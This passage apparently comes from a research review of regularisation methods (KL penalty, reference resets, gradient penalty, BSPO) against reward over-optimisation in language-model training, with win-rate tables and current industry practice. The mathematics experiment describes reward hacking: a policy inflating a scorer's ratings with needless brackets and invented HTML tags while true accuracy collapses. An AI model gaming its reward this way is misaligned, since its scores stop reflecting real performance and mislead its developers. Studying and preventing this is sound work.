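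Their objective subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. Training then favours flat maxima, where a small change in the parameters barely changes the reward. The method estimates the extra term by taking a small step along the gradient and recalculating it. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

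The table shows win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the training preferences and judged the results. Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one.

| Regularisation | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy | 3B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
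| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

School mathematics problems gave a clearer test, because a program could check the answers. A small language model scored answers during training, and the policy learned to raise those scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5 per cent and ended at 1.9 per cent without regularisation, 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with the gradient penalty.

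Reference resets show that the result of training depends on more than the objective's optimum. Each reset multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so i rounds of training have the same optimum as one round with β/i. But in a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, no single KL strength matched the gold reward that resets achieved. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the flatter regions that training reaches in each round.

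Their theory assumes continuous, normally distributed actions, but language models choose discrete tokens. They also warn that the gradient penalty may favour a maximum that is flat but wrong. A reward that rises steadily with length has no sharp peak, so the sharpness argument is no reason to distrust it.

### Combined methods and current practice

BSPO combines a regularised reward with a restrained policy, but its main experiments hold the regularised reward fixed and vary only the policy method. Wang and colleagues test methods of both kinds and plot reward against KL divergence, but the peaks occur at different KL values. The main experiments in these papers lack a comparison of gold rewards at equal KL for four policies, trained with and without a regularised reward and with and without a restraint on the policy.

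Ackermann and colleagues, the best source on 2026 practice among these papers, call a KL penalty the most common safeguard when the reward is a trained model. When rules check the answers, developers already disagreed in 2025 about whether to use the penalty. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of language models, dropped it so that the policy could move further from the reference policy, while the Kimi developers kept it to stabilise training.
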